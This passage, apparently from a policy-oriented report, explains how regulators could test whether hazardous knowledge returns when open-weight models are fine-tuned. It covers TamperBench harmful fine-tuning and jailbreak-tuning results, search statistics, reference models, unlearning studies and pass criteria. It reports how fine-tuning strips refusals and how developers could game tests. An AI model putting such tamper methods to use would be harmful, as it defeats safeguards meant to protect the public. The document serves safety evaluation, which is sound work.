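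The six harmful fine-tuning methods produced average harmfulness scores between 0.76 and 0.84 across the 21 models and left general ability largely intact. One form of jailbreak-tuning gave the highest score on 14 models. All the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless text also raised harmfulness, but by less.

The results for one defence, Triplet, show how much the protocol matters. The abstract of *TamperBench* for a 2026 workshop described Triplet as often the most robust defence. In the KDD version, the model with Triplet averages 0.85 under malicious modifications, the same as the undefended model. By then the team had made at least some of its tests harsher. For example, it had raised the harmful share of the training data for jailbreak-tuning from 2% to 100%.

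The results provide little evidence about larger models. The team ran 30-trial searches on one model with 32 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, which scored 0.86 and 0.93 after LoRA training on 64 harmful examples. Smaller models from the same families scored 0.81 and 0.83.

More importantly, these experiments measure the loss of refusals, not the return of missing knowledge. StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so a model that knows nothing about a subject might still score well by confidently making up an answer. TamperBench's software can also score models on WMDP, so the search could be used for a capability-recovery test if the trials were longer. At 2,048 tokens per example, 1,024 steps on one processor cover at most 33.6 million tokens, about a ninth of what O'Brien and colleagues used.

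### The utility floor

A utility floor limits how much general ability a model may lose. When TamperBench removed this floor, harmfulness scores often rose further, but some models lost much of their general ability. Under full-parameter fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with dangerous requests but is unlikely to give much useful help.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used no floor when it searched over the number of relearning steps. It settled on 600 and deliberately ignored the damage to the model, to get the strongest possible relearning from data other than the forgotten facts.

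The floor makes sense for the cost claim, because a misuser needs a model that can still reason and follow instructions. For the absence claim, even a damaged model is informative. If it correctly answers held-back questions that the training text could not have taught it, the knowledge was already in its weights. The tester should therefore select one trial with the floor and one without it, and report both.

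The standard also has to define the floor precisely. A 10% drop from 45% could mean a floor of 40.5% if the drop is relative, or 35% if it is in percentage points. The number of questions also matters. An early version of TamperBench used 140, which at 45% accuracy gives a standard error of about 4.2 points, nearly as large as the 4.5-point drop permitted on the stricter reading. The KDD version used 560, which halves the standard error.

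The floor shouldn't include questions from the field under test, since a gain in biology could hide losses elsewhere. It also shouldn't depend on exact formatting, because a trial could restore dangerous knowledge and still fall below the floor if the model no longer formats its answers correctly. One defended model in TamperBench scored 18%, partly because 22% of its answers didn't give a letter. When another language model graded the same answers by their meaning, the score rose to 24%.

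### How many trials

Suppose a share *p* of the settings in the search space would restore the capability. If the tester draws *n* settings independently at random, the chance that all of them miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of settings that work | Chance of missing with 5 trials | Chance of missing with 40 trials | Trials needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 0.01% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 1.5% | 29 |
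| 5% | 77% | 13% | 59 |
| 2% | 90% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 95% | 67% | 299 |

If 5% of settings work, about one in eight laboratories running 40 random trials would wrongly conclude that the capability didn't return. After 59 random trials without a success, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the settings in the search space work. This doesn't rule out a working setting that a lucky or experienced misuser might find.

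The share of settings that work depends on how the regulator draws the search space. Suppose recovery needs a learning rate within one particular factor of ten and one of the two longest step counts. A random trial in TamperBench's space meets each condition a third of the time, so 11% of settings work and all 40 trials miss 0.9% of the time. If a cautious regulator doubled the learning-rate range to six factors of ten, only 5.6% of settings would work and all 40 trials would miss 10% of the time. A wider space therefore needs more trials to be equally thorough. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), the original AlgoPerf paper, likewise found that successful training algorithms need search spaces tailored to the number of trials.

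The formula doesn't apply to a guided search like TamperBench's, because each setting depends on earlier results. A guided search usually begins with some random trials, estimates how the score varies with the settings and then concentrates on promising regions. If one trial raises the score from 25% to 32%, the program can try similar settings and may soon reach 55%. This way, 40 guided trials can do much better than 40 random ones. If every early trial stays at the guessing rate, the program can't tell which settings are promising and may choose new ones based on random fluctuations.

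Dodge and colleagues note that adaptive searches are generally less reproducible and harder to run in parallel, and that manual search is the least reproducible because different people make different decisions. A standard can combine the methods by starting with enough random trials for the calculation above to hold, then adding guided trials to improve on the best of them.

### Reporting the expected best score

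Dodge and colleagues also show how to present a random search so that readers can judge the effect of its size. From the scores of all the trials, they estimate the best score that a search of *n* trials would find on average:

E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ).

Here V is the score of a random trial, and the sum runs over every score v that occurred. The probabilities are the shares of trials that scored at or below v and strictly below v. The difference in brackets is the chance that the best of *n* scores is v.

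For example, suppose 38 of 40 trials score 27% and two score 55%. The expected best score is 28% for one trial, 33% for five, 38% for ten and 51% for 40. The last figure is below 55% because another laboratory drawing its own 40 settings would have about a 13% chance of missing the ones that work. A regulator who saw only "55%" would not know that recovery depended on two of the 40 trials.

The method works only for independent trials, so the curve has to exclude guided ones. Dodge and colleagues don't extend the curve beyond the number of trials run, but *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) does, by fitting a simple mathematical form to searches of 48 trials. Its uncertainty bands continued past 48 trials, while bands that didn't assume this form became uninformative after eight. But the fit relies on trials that come close to the best setting, so it can't predict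 what would happen if a search in which every trial failed were continued.

### Why the best trial looks too good

Choosing the best of many trials exaggerates recovery, because the best score is partly luck. A model that knows nothing about biology and guesses on the 868 questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept will score 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. If it guesses afresh in each of 60 trials, its best score will average about 28.4%, or about 33% on a test with only 157 questions, the number Deeb and Roger used for scoring. A test that fails any model scoring more than a few points above chance would fail this one, even though it had recovered nothing.

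The same effect appears in ordinary machine learning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 10% of cases, the setting that looked best in the search did worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried. TamperBench reports the highest score among the eligible trials, so small differences, such as a worst case of 0.87 with Triplet and 0.88 without it, may be noise.

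Using fresh questions for the verdict removes this bias. The tester divides the scoring questions in advance, by fact, into one set for choosing the trial and another for the verdict. This makes the verdict less precise, since splitting 868 questions in half raises the standard error for a guessing model from 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points.

To check how reliably the setting works, the tester repeats the chosen run with new random seeds and scores each rerun on the fresh questions. The seeds change the order of the training examples and the starting values of LoRA's added weights.

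*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the AlgoPerf competition, which had a strict rule for hyperparameter search. Entrants who allowed tuning declared a search space, and the organisers drew five settings from it for each task. They repeated this five times with new seeds and took the median of the best times from each repetition. On one image-recognition task, several entries reached the target in at least one repetition, but only one did so reliably enough to count.

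The median suits a contest that rewards reliability, but a misuser can discard failed runs. If one rerun in five truly restores the capability, a misuser would need about five runs on average to recover it. A recovery test should therefore report the result of every rerun as well as the median.

The regulator has to write the search space for a recovery test, because the developer whose model is being tested wants the search to recover as little capability as possible. AlgoPerf could let entrants write their own search spaces because they wanted the best possible result.

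### Rules for the standard

The rules below apply these lessons. The number of random trials, 60, is the result of the calculation above, rounded up. The numbers of guided trials and reruns are judgement calls.

| What to fix | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Search space | Learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, starting lower for harmless text; listed schedules, text formats and total batch sizes; both LoRA and full-parameter training; AdamW as the optimizer |
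| Edge of the range | If the best trial used a learning rate near either end, the tester extends that end by a factor of ten and runs a stated number of extra trials there |
| Random trials | 60, from a published sequence that any laboratory can regenerate |
| Guided trials | 20 more, with a named program, version and random seed |
| Selection | The highest score on the selection questions, once with the utility floor and once without it |
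| Reruns | Five for each selected setting, with new seeds and fresh questions |
| Report | Every trial, including failed ones, and the expected-best curve for the random trials |

AdamW is a reasonable choice because TamperBench found no stronger attack when it added SGD and Adafactor to one search. The settings can come from a quasirandom sequence, as in AlgoPerf, to spread them more evenly than independent draws would, but the formulas for missed settings and expected best scores are then only approximate.

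The recovery budget should apply to each trial, not to the whole search. A misuser who starts from nothing must also run a search, but once someone publishes working hyperparameters, everyone else needs only one run. The report should still state the total number of trials and the total computation they used. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) recommends multiplying the number of trials by their average computation when comparing models of different sizes.

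At 10 exaFLOPs per trial and the $3.30 per exaFLOP given earlier, 80 trials and five reruns cost about $2,800. At 1,000 exaFLOPs per trial, they cost about $280,000. For budgets that large, the regulator could allow a smaller search around the best settings from the next smaller budget, although the best learning rate may shift as runs get longer.

The tester should search for the best hyperparameters for both the reference model and the tested model, using the same random settings, the same number of guided trials and the same selection rule, and then compare their best results on fresh questions. If the tester ran 60 trials on the tested model and only one on the reference model, luck alone would create about 3.4 points of excess recovery in the 868-question example. Copying the tested model's best setting to the reference model would also be unfair, because the reference model might learn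 best with a different learning rate.

Running the same settings on both models also helps explain why a test shows no gain. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, the reference model went through every variation of the test, and neither it nor the unlearned models gained anything under SGD. The optimizer was therefore too weak to teach any of them, so the result was not evidence that unlearning had worked.

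## Building and using a reference model that never saw the hazardous data

A model's score after fine-tuning reflects both the capability it already had and what the fine-tuning added. A reference model helps separate the two. Because it never saw the hazardous data, any gain it makes on the dangerous subject during the test must come from the fine-tuning. If the tested model gains more from the same fine-tuning, its weights probably still held part of the capability.

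Suppose both models score 27% on a four-choice test. After the same 500 training steps, the tested model scores 52% and the reference model 38%. The reference model's 11-point rise shows how much the training text can teach. The other 14 points of the tested model's 25-point gain are the excess recovery. If an unfiltered twin scores 65%, the tested model started 38 points below it and regained 25 of them.

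*From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, turns this reasoning into a criterion for unlearning. After both models receive the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model should do no better on the forgotten data than a model retrained without that data. The criterion's reliability depends on how closely the two models otherwise match, since any other difference can also change how fast they learn.

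### From relearn time to the anamnesis index

The comparison comes from work on image classifiers. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) proposed ways to make a classifier forget chosen images. Among other things, it measured the *relearn time*, the number of epochs of training on the forgotten images needed for the loss to fall to a fixed threshold. The new methods lengthened the relearn time and brought it closer to that of a model that had never seen the images, which suggested that these methods had removed more information.

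Because relearn time also depends on how hard the subject is, the *anamnesis index*, named after the Greek word for recollection, divides the tested model's time by the reference model's:

AIN = t(tested model) ÷ t(reference model).

Here t is the amount of training a model needs to come within α% of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten data. According to *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of the field, an index near 1 indicates effective unlearning, while one far below 1 suggests that the model still holds some of the information.

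The step counts in *Beyond Data Filtering* suggest what values to expect. If its strictly filtered model is the reference, the ratio is 325/350, or 0.93, for the weakly filtered model and at most 50/350, or 0.14, for the RMU model.

Because the index depends on a single threshold, a model that regains most of a capability in ten steps and then levels off just below the threshold would get a high index, or none at all. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) avoids this problem by training an unlearned classifier on the forgotten images for 100 epochs and adding up its error after each one, so that fast early recovery lowers the total. Measuring excess recovery at every budget on the ladder also avoids the problem, and gives results in percentage points, which are easier for a regulator to interpret.

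Some researchers want a closer match than either measure requires. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that an unlearned model should resemble a retrained one in its internal representations as well as its output. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) goes further and counts unlearning as successful only if nobody can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. All the methods the researchers tried on an image classifier failed this test.

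That standard is stricter than a regulator needs, because a model would fail it over a harmless difference in the weights. It may also be impossible to meet for now. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to mid-2026 and found no family of methods that produces the equivalent of a retrained model.

### Three experiments with a model that never saw the data

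Siddiqui and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They trained a small classifier on 50,000 images in ten classes, then used various unlearning methods to remove the influence of 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They also trained a classifier from scratch without those pictures. Several of the methods appeared to have worked, because accuracy on the removed pictures fell to around 50%, close to that of the classifier trained without them.

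The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the retained pictures alone. With some methods, including circuit breaking, accuracy on the removed pictures jumped to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed just under 50%. The retrained model's flat score shows that the labels of the removed pictures could not be worked out from the retained ones, so the unlearned models must have kept the information.

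The difference appeared only with unusual pictures. The retrained model recognised ordinary aeroplanes almost perfectly without having seen those particular ones, so it behaved like the unlearned models. Similarly, if the reference model can already answer an exam question before fine-tuning, that question can't reveal retained knowledge. The tester should therefore also report excess recovery on the questions the reference model could not answer at the start.

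The researchers also used the retrained model to measure information injection directly. When they added some of the removed aeroplanes to the fine-tuning data, its accuracy on the rest rose a little. Accuracy did not rise when the removed pictures came from all ten classes, because a model learns nothing about an odd picture of a lorry from an odd picture of a frog.

Recovery was probably fast because unlearning had barely changed the weights. Methods that changed them more resisted relearning better, but they also tended to lower the model's general accuracy.

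In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether identical behaviour is enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. The English-only model, which they call the oracle, is the reference model here. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until almost no difference remained. For comparison, they trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle in the same way.

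The three models now behaved almost identically. The researchers fine-tuned each on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and compared the best results. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly. The other two learned it much more slowly, at similar speeds.

The formal definition of exact unlearning compares only the answers that two models give. The bilingual model came very close to satisfying it on both languages while its weights still held the capability, so a regulator who compared the tested and reference models without fine-tuning them could be badly misled.

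In the language experiment, the bilingual model had trained on twice as much text as the oracle, so some of its advantage might have come from the extra training. A second experiment avoided this by training both models for 1,000 steps, with additional English text replacing the multiplication and division problems in the oracle's data. Again, the model that had once known how to multiply and divide relearned faster after copying the oracle.

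O'Brien and colleagues made the comparison with 6.9-billion-parameter models and a subject closer to a real hazard. The models had the same architecture and were trained on the same number of tokens, so training the filtered ones took slightly more than one pass through their remaining text.

The filters' keywords came from 24,453 biology documents that accompany WMDP, and the strict filter removed any document that contained at least two of these keywords. The milder filter used its classifier only on the final 50 billion training tokens, a stage with more specialist material. In that stage, it removed 4.96% of the documents, while the strict filter removed 9.36%.

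The team then fine-tuned all the models on those documents in the same way, twice updating all weights and twice using LoRA, and averaged the results. Comparing the filtered models with their unfiltered twin shows how well filtering withstands fine-tuning. The filtered models can also serve as reference models for the circuit-broken model. Its multiple-choice score was lower than theirs before fine-tuning and higher afterward, as we would expect if it had retained the knowledge.

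The study probably overstates how well the filters would work in general, because their keywords came from the same documents that were used as fine-tuning data in the test. A developer filtering a subject with less distinctive vocabulary might do worse.

### When the tested model relearns more slowly

An unlearned model can also relearn more slowly than the reference model. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, found both faster and slower relearning in small image generators. They removed the digit 1 from a model that draws handwritten digits, and male faces from a model that draws faces. They then trained each unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 of the forgotten images and measured how much the share of forgotten content in its output changed. The table shows that change divided by the change in a model trained only on the retained images and then given the same 50 steps. Unlike the anamnesis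 index, this ratio is *above* 1 when the unlearned model recovers faster.

| Unlearning method | Digit 1 | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | – |
| Ascent-descent | 0.32 | – |
| Feature unlearning | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S | 0.29 | 1.53 |

Each figure comes from a single run and a sample of 128 generated images. For the face, the ratios are consistent with a change of 70 images for the retrained model and 93 to 107 for the unlearned models. For the digit, they are consistent with a change of 111 images for the retrained model and 29 to 35 for the unlearned models that recovered at all.

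The face results are easy to interpret, since the unlearned models must have kept something. The digit results support a weaker conclusion than Mandal and Gottwald's, which is that unlearning succeeded. A model that has only lost the data should relearn about as fast as a model that never had it. If it relearns at a third of that speed or less, something other than the missing data must be slowing it down.

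General damage may be the cause for gradient ascent and ascent-descent, because models unlearned with these methods produced unrecognisable images. It is a poor explanation for the other four methods, which left image quality almost unchanged. Unlearning with those methods may instead have pushed the weights away from the digit 1, so fine-tuning had to reverse that push before the model could generate the digit again.

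*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* provides evidence for this explanation. The longer a network had trained on text without certain grammatical rules, the longer it took to relearn them. The delay started to grow while simple classifiers could still read the rules from the network's activations with almost perfect accuracy. The network still represented the rules, but they had become less and less probable in its output, and relearning had to undo that as well.

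Retained knowledge speeds up relearning and suppression slows it down, so excess recovery reflects the balance of the two. A positive result is good evidence of retained knowledge, but a model could retain a good deal and still show zero or negative excess recovery. Developers can exploit this with unlearning methods designed to delay relearning.

Applying the developer's unlearning method to a copy of the reference model could separate the effects. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, the tested model scores 34%, the ordinary reference model 38% and the treated copy 28%. The tested model is six points ahead of a model with the same suppression and no knowledge to recover, though it would look safe if compared only with the ordinary reference model. This control adds little computation, because unlearning takes far less than pretraining. It needs trials on harmless subjects first, since an unlearning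 method may act differently on a model that has nothing to forget.

### The Evo 2 studies and the missing twin

Two studies of Evo 2 show how much less researchers can learn without a comparison model. Evo 2 learns to predict DNA sequences, and its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Both teams fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version to see whether this protection would last, but neither had a version trained on the unfiltered data.

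Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and measured its perplexity on 12 others. Perplexity is 4 for a model that can only guess among the four DNA letters, and it falls as predictions improve. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 181 genomes of phages, which Evo 2's developers had not excluded from its training data.

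| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity on the 12 genomes |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on phages | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 3.55 |

Judging by the control, about a third of the improvement (0.10 out of 0.28) had nothing to do with human viruses. Some of that third may have come from repairing any damage done when the team shortened the length of sequence the model can process. The remaining difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant.

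But the phage version can't show how much of the lost capability came back. Fine-tuning would have closed 85% of the gap if an unfiltered Evo 2 scored 3.50 on these genomes, but only 21% if it scored 2.50. The same perplexity after fine-tuning could therefore support a claim that the safeguard had failed or that it had mostly held.

The team also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help an unfamiliar virus evade antibodies. The version trained on human viruses scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the other two did no better than guessing. A specialised tool scored 0.8. Comparing the models with that tool helps in judging added risk, but it doesn't show what the filter had removed.

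*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) measured how well Evo 2's predictions about viral mutations agreed with laboratory results. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps, which took 29 H100 hours, raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. This was close to the score of ESM 2, whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. But ESM 2 reads proteins instead of DNA, has a different design and needed a different scoring formula, so its score doesn't show what an unfiltered Evo 2 would have achieved.

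The team had a similar problem when it measured perplexity. Within 50 fine-tuning steps, Evo 2 predicted the DNA of a virus species left out of the fine-tuning data as well as it predicted harmless bacterial DNA. Recovery was much weaker when a whole genus was left out, and in one virus family 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Harmless DNA is a convenient baseline, but it may be easier or harder to predict than viral DNA. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data could show when recovery was complete.

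One of the study's controls, a comparison with the ordinary language model Llama 3.1, was more informative. The researchers fitted simple linear predictors to Evo 2's internal activations, without fine-tuning the model, and got a correlation of 0.159 with the mutation data. They concluded that Evo 2 already encoded relevant knowledge. Its correlation was 53% higher than the one they got from Llama 3.1 with the same method, which puts Llama's at about 0.10.

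A model with no training in genetics therefore achieved roughly two-thirds of the correlation. Much of it probably came from the 5,600 labelled mutations used to fit the predictors. The rest could be knowledge of viruses that got past the filter, or general knowledge of how genes work. A DNA model trained under a stricter filter could help separate these explanations. The UK protein study, by contrast, had an unfiltered counterpart at every model size, which made it possible to tell when each gap closed.

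### Making the reference model a fair match

Filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones, and each error biases the test differently. If hazardous documents slip through, the reference model has already learned part of the subject, so it learns the rest faster, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. If 0.1% of a 550-billion-token dataset is hazardous and a filter catches 95% of the hazardous text, the reference model still trains on 27.5 million hazardous tokens. That is about twice as much unwanted text as the RMU model in *Beyond Data Filtering* needed for full recovery.

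Filtering too much out of the reference model's training data makes the tested model look worse. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately preferred to remove too much, and their strict filter inevitably removed some ordinary biology along with the hazardous text. A reference model with gaps in basic biology may be slow to learn advanced biology. An honest developer's model could then show excess recovery only because its training data included the basic biology that the reference model missed.

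Training two reference models, one on strictly filtered data and one on mildly filtered data, would show how much the choice of filter matters. If both lead to the same verdict, the regulator doesn't need to decide which filter is right. If the verdicts differ, the result depends on which data the developer counted as hazardous, and the regulator should treat it as inconclusive.

The reference model also has to match the tested model in size, architecture, tokenizer and training settings. Because the filter removes data, the two models can't match in both total tokens and amount of ordinary text. The developer can keep the total equal, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or the ordinary text, as Lee and colleagues did in their language experiment. The choice hardly matters when the filter removes a small share of the data, but when it removes half, equal totals are safer, because a model trained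 on twice as many tokens may learn anything faster.

The reference model should go through all the training the tested model did, including the later stages, except for the hazardous data and the unlearning. Most released models are trained to follow instructions, and many are trained to refuse some requests. If the reference model skipped those stages, it might score lower just because it answers in the wrong format.

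Two models trained on identical data will differ somewhat, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order. Repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds doesn't capture this variation, which arises during pretraining. Training several large reference models would be too expensive, but a developer could train five small ones with different seeds and report how much their recovery varies. The pass criterion would then need a margin at least that wide.

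### Proving what the reference model was trained on

Developers have a reason to cheat on the reference model. If they secretly train it on some of the hazardous data, it will recover faster in the test, and the tested model's excess recovery over the reference will be smaller.

One safeguard is a training log. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the batches of data used between saves. An auditor picks a few intervals, repeats the training on the recorded batches and checks that the resulting weights match the saved ones.

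Brimhall and colleagues describe research showing that a developer could forge such a log. Each training step depends on the average effect of the examples in a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. A developer who trained on hazardous data could search the harmless data for batches that produce almost identical steps and list those in the log instead. An auditor who repeated the training from the log would then get a matching result, within the small numerical differences that an audit has to tolerate.

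The forgery depends on choosing the batches afterwards. A standard can make that much harder by requiring the developer to commit to four things before training begins:

- the filtered dataset, by depositing a copy and its cryptographic fingerprint;
- the order of the data, generated from a random seed that the regulator supplies;
- the starting weights, generated from the same seed, so that the developer can't begin with a model that already knows the subject;
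- the training code and settings.

An auditor can then check that the log follows the agreed order and search the deposited dataset for hazardous documents that the filter missed. For small models, an accredited laboratory could avoid the problem by using the developer's code to train the reference model itself.

### Cost and cheaper substitutes

A full reference model costs about as much to train as the model it is compared with. At $4 per H100-hour, one of O'Brien and colleagues' models cost roughly $62,000, and filtering the data took 80 H100s a day and a half, adding about $11,500. At the same price, a model at the European threshold for systemic risk costs about $33 million. Few developers would pay that again for a model they can't sell, so tests of large models will probably need a substitute for a full reference model.

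The developer trains pairs of small versions of the model, one with the hazardous data and one without, applies the same safeguard to both, and extrapolates the trend to the full-size model. The table assumes 20 training tokens per parameter and a compute price of $3.30 per exaFLOP.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Cost of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 6 billion | 11 exaFLOPs | $36 |
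| 1 billion | 20 billion | 120 exaFLOPs | $400 |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 1,080 exaFLOPs | $3,600 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5,880 exaFLOPs | $19,400 |

All four pairs together would cost about $47,000, or more if the developer trains its large model on more text per parameter and the small models have to match that ratio.

The weak point is extrapolating from small models to large ones. Muse Spark Open has about 450 times as many parameters as the largest model in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and existing studies disagree about how recovery changes with model size. Small models may also know too little to score above chance on an expert exam, in which case the tester has to measure their loss on hazardous text instead. Testing a small pair of models checks the developer's method but would miss a mistake made only in the large training run.

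A developer can get models with and without a hazardous capability from a single training run by arranging for hazardous text to change only a designated group of weights, which can then be kept or deleted. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes a method of this kind. The two versions share the same seed, data order and ordinary training, which removes most of the matching problems. But the version without the capability still comes from a run that included the hazardous data, and hazardous text that the developer failed to label can still affect the shared weights. The regulator would first need evidence from small models that such versions learn the capability as slowly as models trained without the hazardous data. The method also can't provide an independent reference if the developer is using it as the safeguard under test.

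**Distillation.** Lee and colleagues trained a randomly initialised model to copy an unlearned model. In some cases, the copy relearned the removed capability almost as slowly as the oracle. A partial version of distillation, which adds noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairs it, matched the robustness of retraining with perfect filtering while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, so it could help where filtering all the data is impractical.

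A student's value as a reference, though, is limited by how well its teacher unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearned teacher still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems, and its student was less resistant to relearning. Using such a student as the reference would understate excess recovery. The saving from using a student is also modest.

O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models along with the training data, so any laboratory can calibrate its procedure by fine-tuning the same pair and checking that the results tell them apart. But the models are a poor reference for another developer's model, because a larger or better-trained model will learn a new subject faster even if it never saw the hazardous data, and the test would count that as excess recovery.

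Developers save checkpoints of a model during training. They could build the reference model by taking a checkpoint from before the first hazardous document and continuing training without such documents. Brimhall and colleagues note that in the worst case this takes as much training as starting again, because the unwanted data may appear in the first batch. That is likely in ordinary pretraining, since the data comes in random order.

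A developer who plans for the test can avoid this by strictly filtering the early data and holding back all the hazardous text until a final stage of training. In O'Brien and colleagues' training schedule, the final stage was 50 billion of 550 billion tokens, so repeating it without the hazardous text would add only about 9% to the computation, or $3 million for the $33 million model. The resulting reference model would share most of its training history with the tested model, which makes it the best match of any substitute.

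A regulator could reasonably require a full reference model up to about 7 billion parameters, and small pairs plus a planned checkpoint above that size. Developers of existing large models can't go back and plan a checkpoint, so small pairs are their most practical option. In those cases, the regulator should treat any finding that a capability is absent as provisional. A developer who can't supply a suitable reference can still try to show that recovery is expensive, because testing that claim doesn't require a reference.

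## Writing the pass criterion

After fine-tuning, the tester has scores for several models at several budgets, and the regulator needs a rule for deciding from them whether the tested model passes. In the formulas below, T(*b*) is the tested model's score on fresh questions after fine-tuning with budget *b* and the best hyperparameters found in the search. R(*b*) is the reference model's score under the same conditions.

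### Four criteria

The simplest criterion is a ceiling on the score after the full budget *B*:

T(B) ≤ c.

This gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model needs more training than *B* to exceed *c*, and the answer is yes if the model stays below *c*. If the regulator sets *c* at the score of the best model that people can already download, the same formula tests whether the model adds risk.

A minimum cost fixes the score and measures the training:

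C(s) ≥ C_min, where C(s) is the smallest budget at which T(b) ≥ s.

This also settles whether recovery takes the claimed amount of compute, and it gives a figure that a regulator can compare between models. It takes more work than a ceiling because the tester has to keep increasing the compute budget until the capability returns. Testers score models only at checkpoints, so they get an interval for C(s) rather than an exact value. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues tested needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, so it would pass a minimum of 10 and fail a minimum of 30. With a minimum of 20, the tester would have to score more checkpoints to know whether the model passed.

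The third criterion is a margin on excess recovery:

E(b) = T(b) − R(b) < M.

It settles the absence claim.

A regulator could also set a limit on a single number that summarizes the whole recovery curve, such as the average score over the run. This favors models that recover late, but it doesn't settle any of the three claims.

### One model, different verdicts

Suppose fine-tuning raises the tested model from 26% to 40% on a four-choice test and the reference model from 26% to 38%. The unfiltered twin scores 60% before and after fine-tuning. The regulator has set a ceiling of 35% and a margin of 5 points. It has also set a minimum-cost rule, under which the model must stay below 43%, halfway between 26% and 60%, for the whole budget. Suppose for now that the scores are exact.

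| Criterion | Claim it settles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 35% | Cost, or added risk | Fails at 40% |
| At least the full budget to reach 43% | Cost | Passes |
| Excess recovery below 5 points | Absence | Passes at 2 points |
| Average over the curve | None | Almost the same as the reference model's |

The results are consistent. The developer was right that the model holds little hazardous knowledge, but anyone with the budget can still teach it enough to exceed the ceiling. The reference model exceeds the ceiling too, so more filtering would not help this developer pass. If 35% really marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, the regulator should use the ceiling to decide whether to allow an open-weight release, and accept the small excess recovery as true but not enough to justify release.

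The two cost rules give different pass-or-fail results only because the regulator set different scores for them, 35% and 43%. With the same score and budget, they would give the same result on any curve that keeps rising.

The criteria can also disagree in the opposite direction. A tested model that ends at 33% while its reference ends at 26% passes the ceiling but has 7 points of excess recovery. It probably has a suppressed capability that this budget only began to restore, and a regulator should expect a larger budget to restore more.

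### TamperTest's summary of the curve

The most developed summary of the curve comes from Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, a framework for comparing how well open-weight models resist fine-tuning. At each step *t*, it multiplies safety by capability. Safety is 1 minus accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and capability is average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The *tamper resistance integral* adds up the product over the run:

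TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt.

Here *T* is the run length, 500 steps, and the software scores the model every 100 steps. The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they must be averages over the run, not sums.

The argument for an integral is that a final score doesn't show when the safeguard failed. For example, two models might both hold a general accuracy of 60% while their hazardous scores jump from 26% to 60%, one at step 50 and the other at step 400. Their final scores would be identical, but their integrals would be 0.26 and 0.40. Multiplying at each step also prevents a model from getting credit for being safe at one time and useful at another.

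Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tuned eleven models on four kinds of training data. Two small models with no special defence, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen3 1.7B, scored highest, at 0.358 and 0.334. Among 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the version with latent adversarial training (LAT) scored 0.321, an undefended one 0.316 and the circuit-broken one 0.297. The version with TAR scored lowest because its general ability had collapsed. Its score is given as 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text.

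These differences are too small to support a ranking. Halving the batch size moved the undefended Llama's value by 0.022, several times the gap between it and the LAT version. Each benchmark had only 100 questions. The undefended model was also Llama 3.1, while the defended ones were built on Llama 3, so the comparison mixes the effect of the defence with that of the base model. Among the defence results, only TAR's collapse is large enough to trust, and it agrees with what Che and colleagues found.

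The integral has a worse problem as a pass criterion, because it can give a higher score to a model with far more hazardous knowledge. A model that scores 26% on hazardous questions and 45% on general ones gets 0.74 × 0.45 = 0.33, while a model that scores 60% and 85% gets 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34. The value also depends on when the tester stops. Over 10,000 steps, the two models that failed at steps 50 and 400 would score 0.24 and 0.25. A regulator can publish the integral next to the full curve, but the regulator should use a utility floor to deal with damaged models and should keep general ability out of the hazard score.

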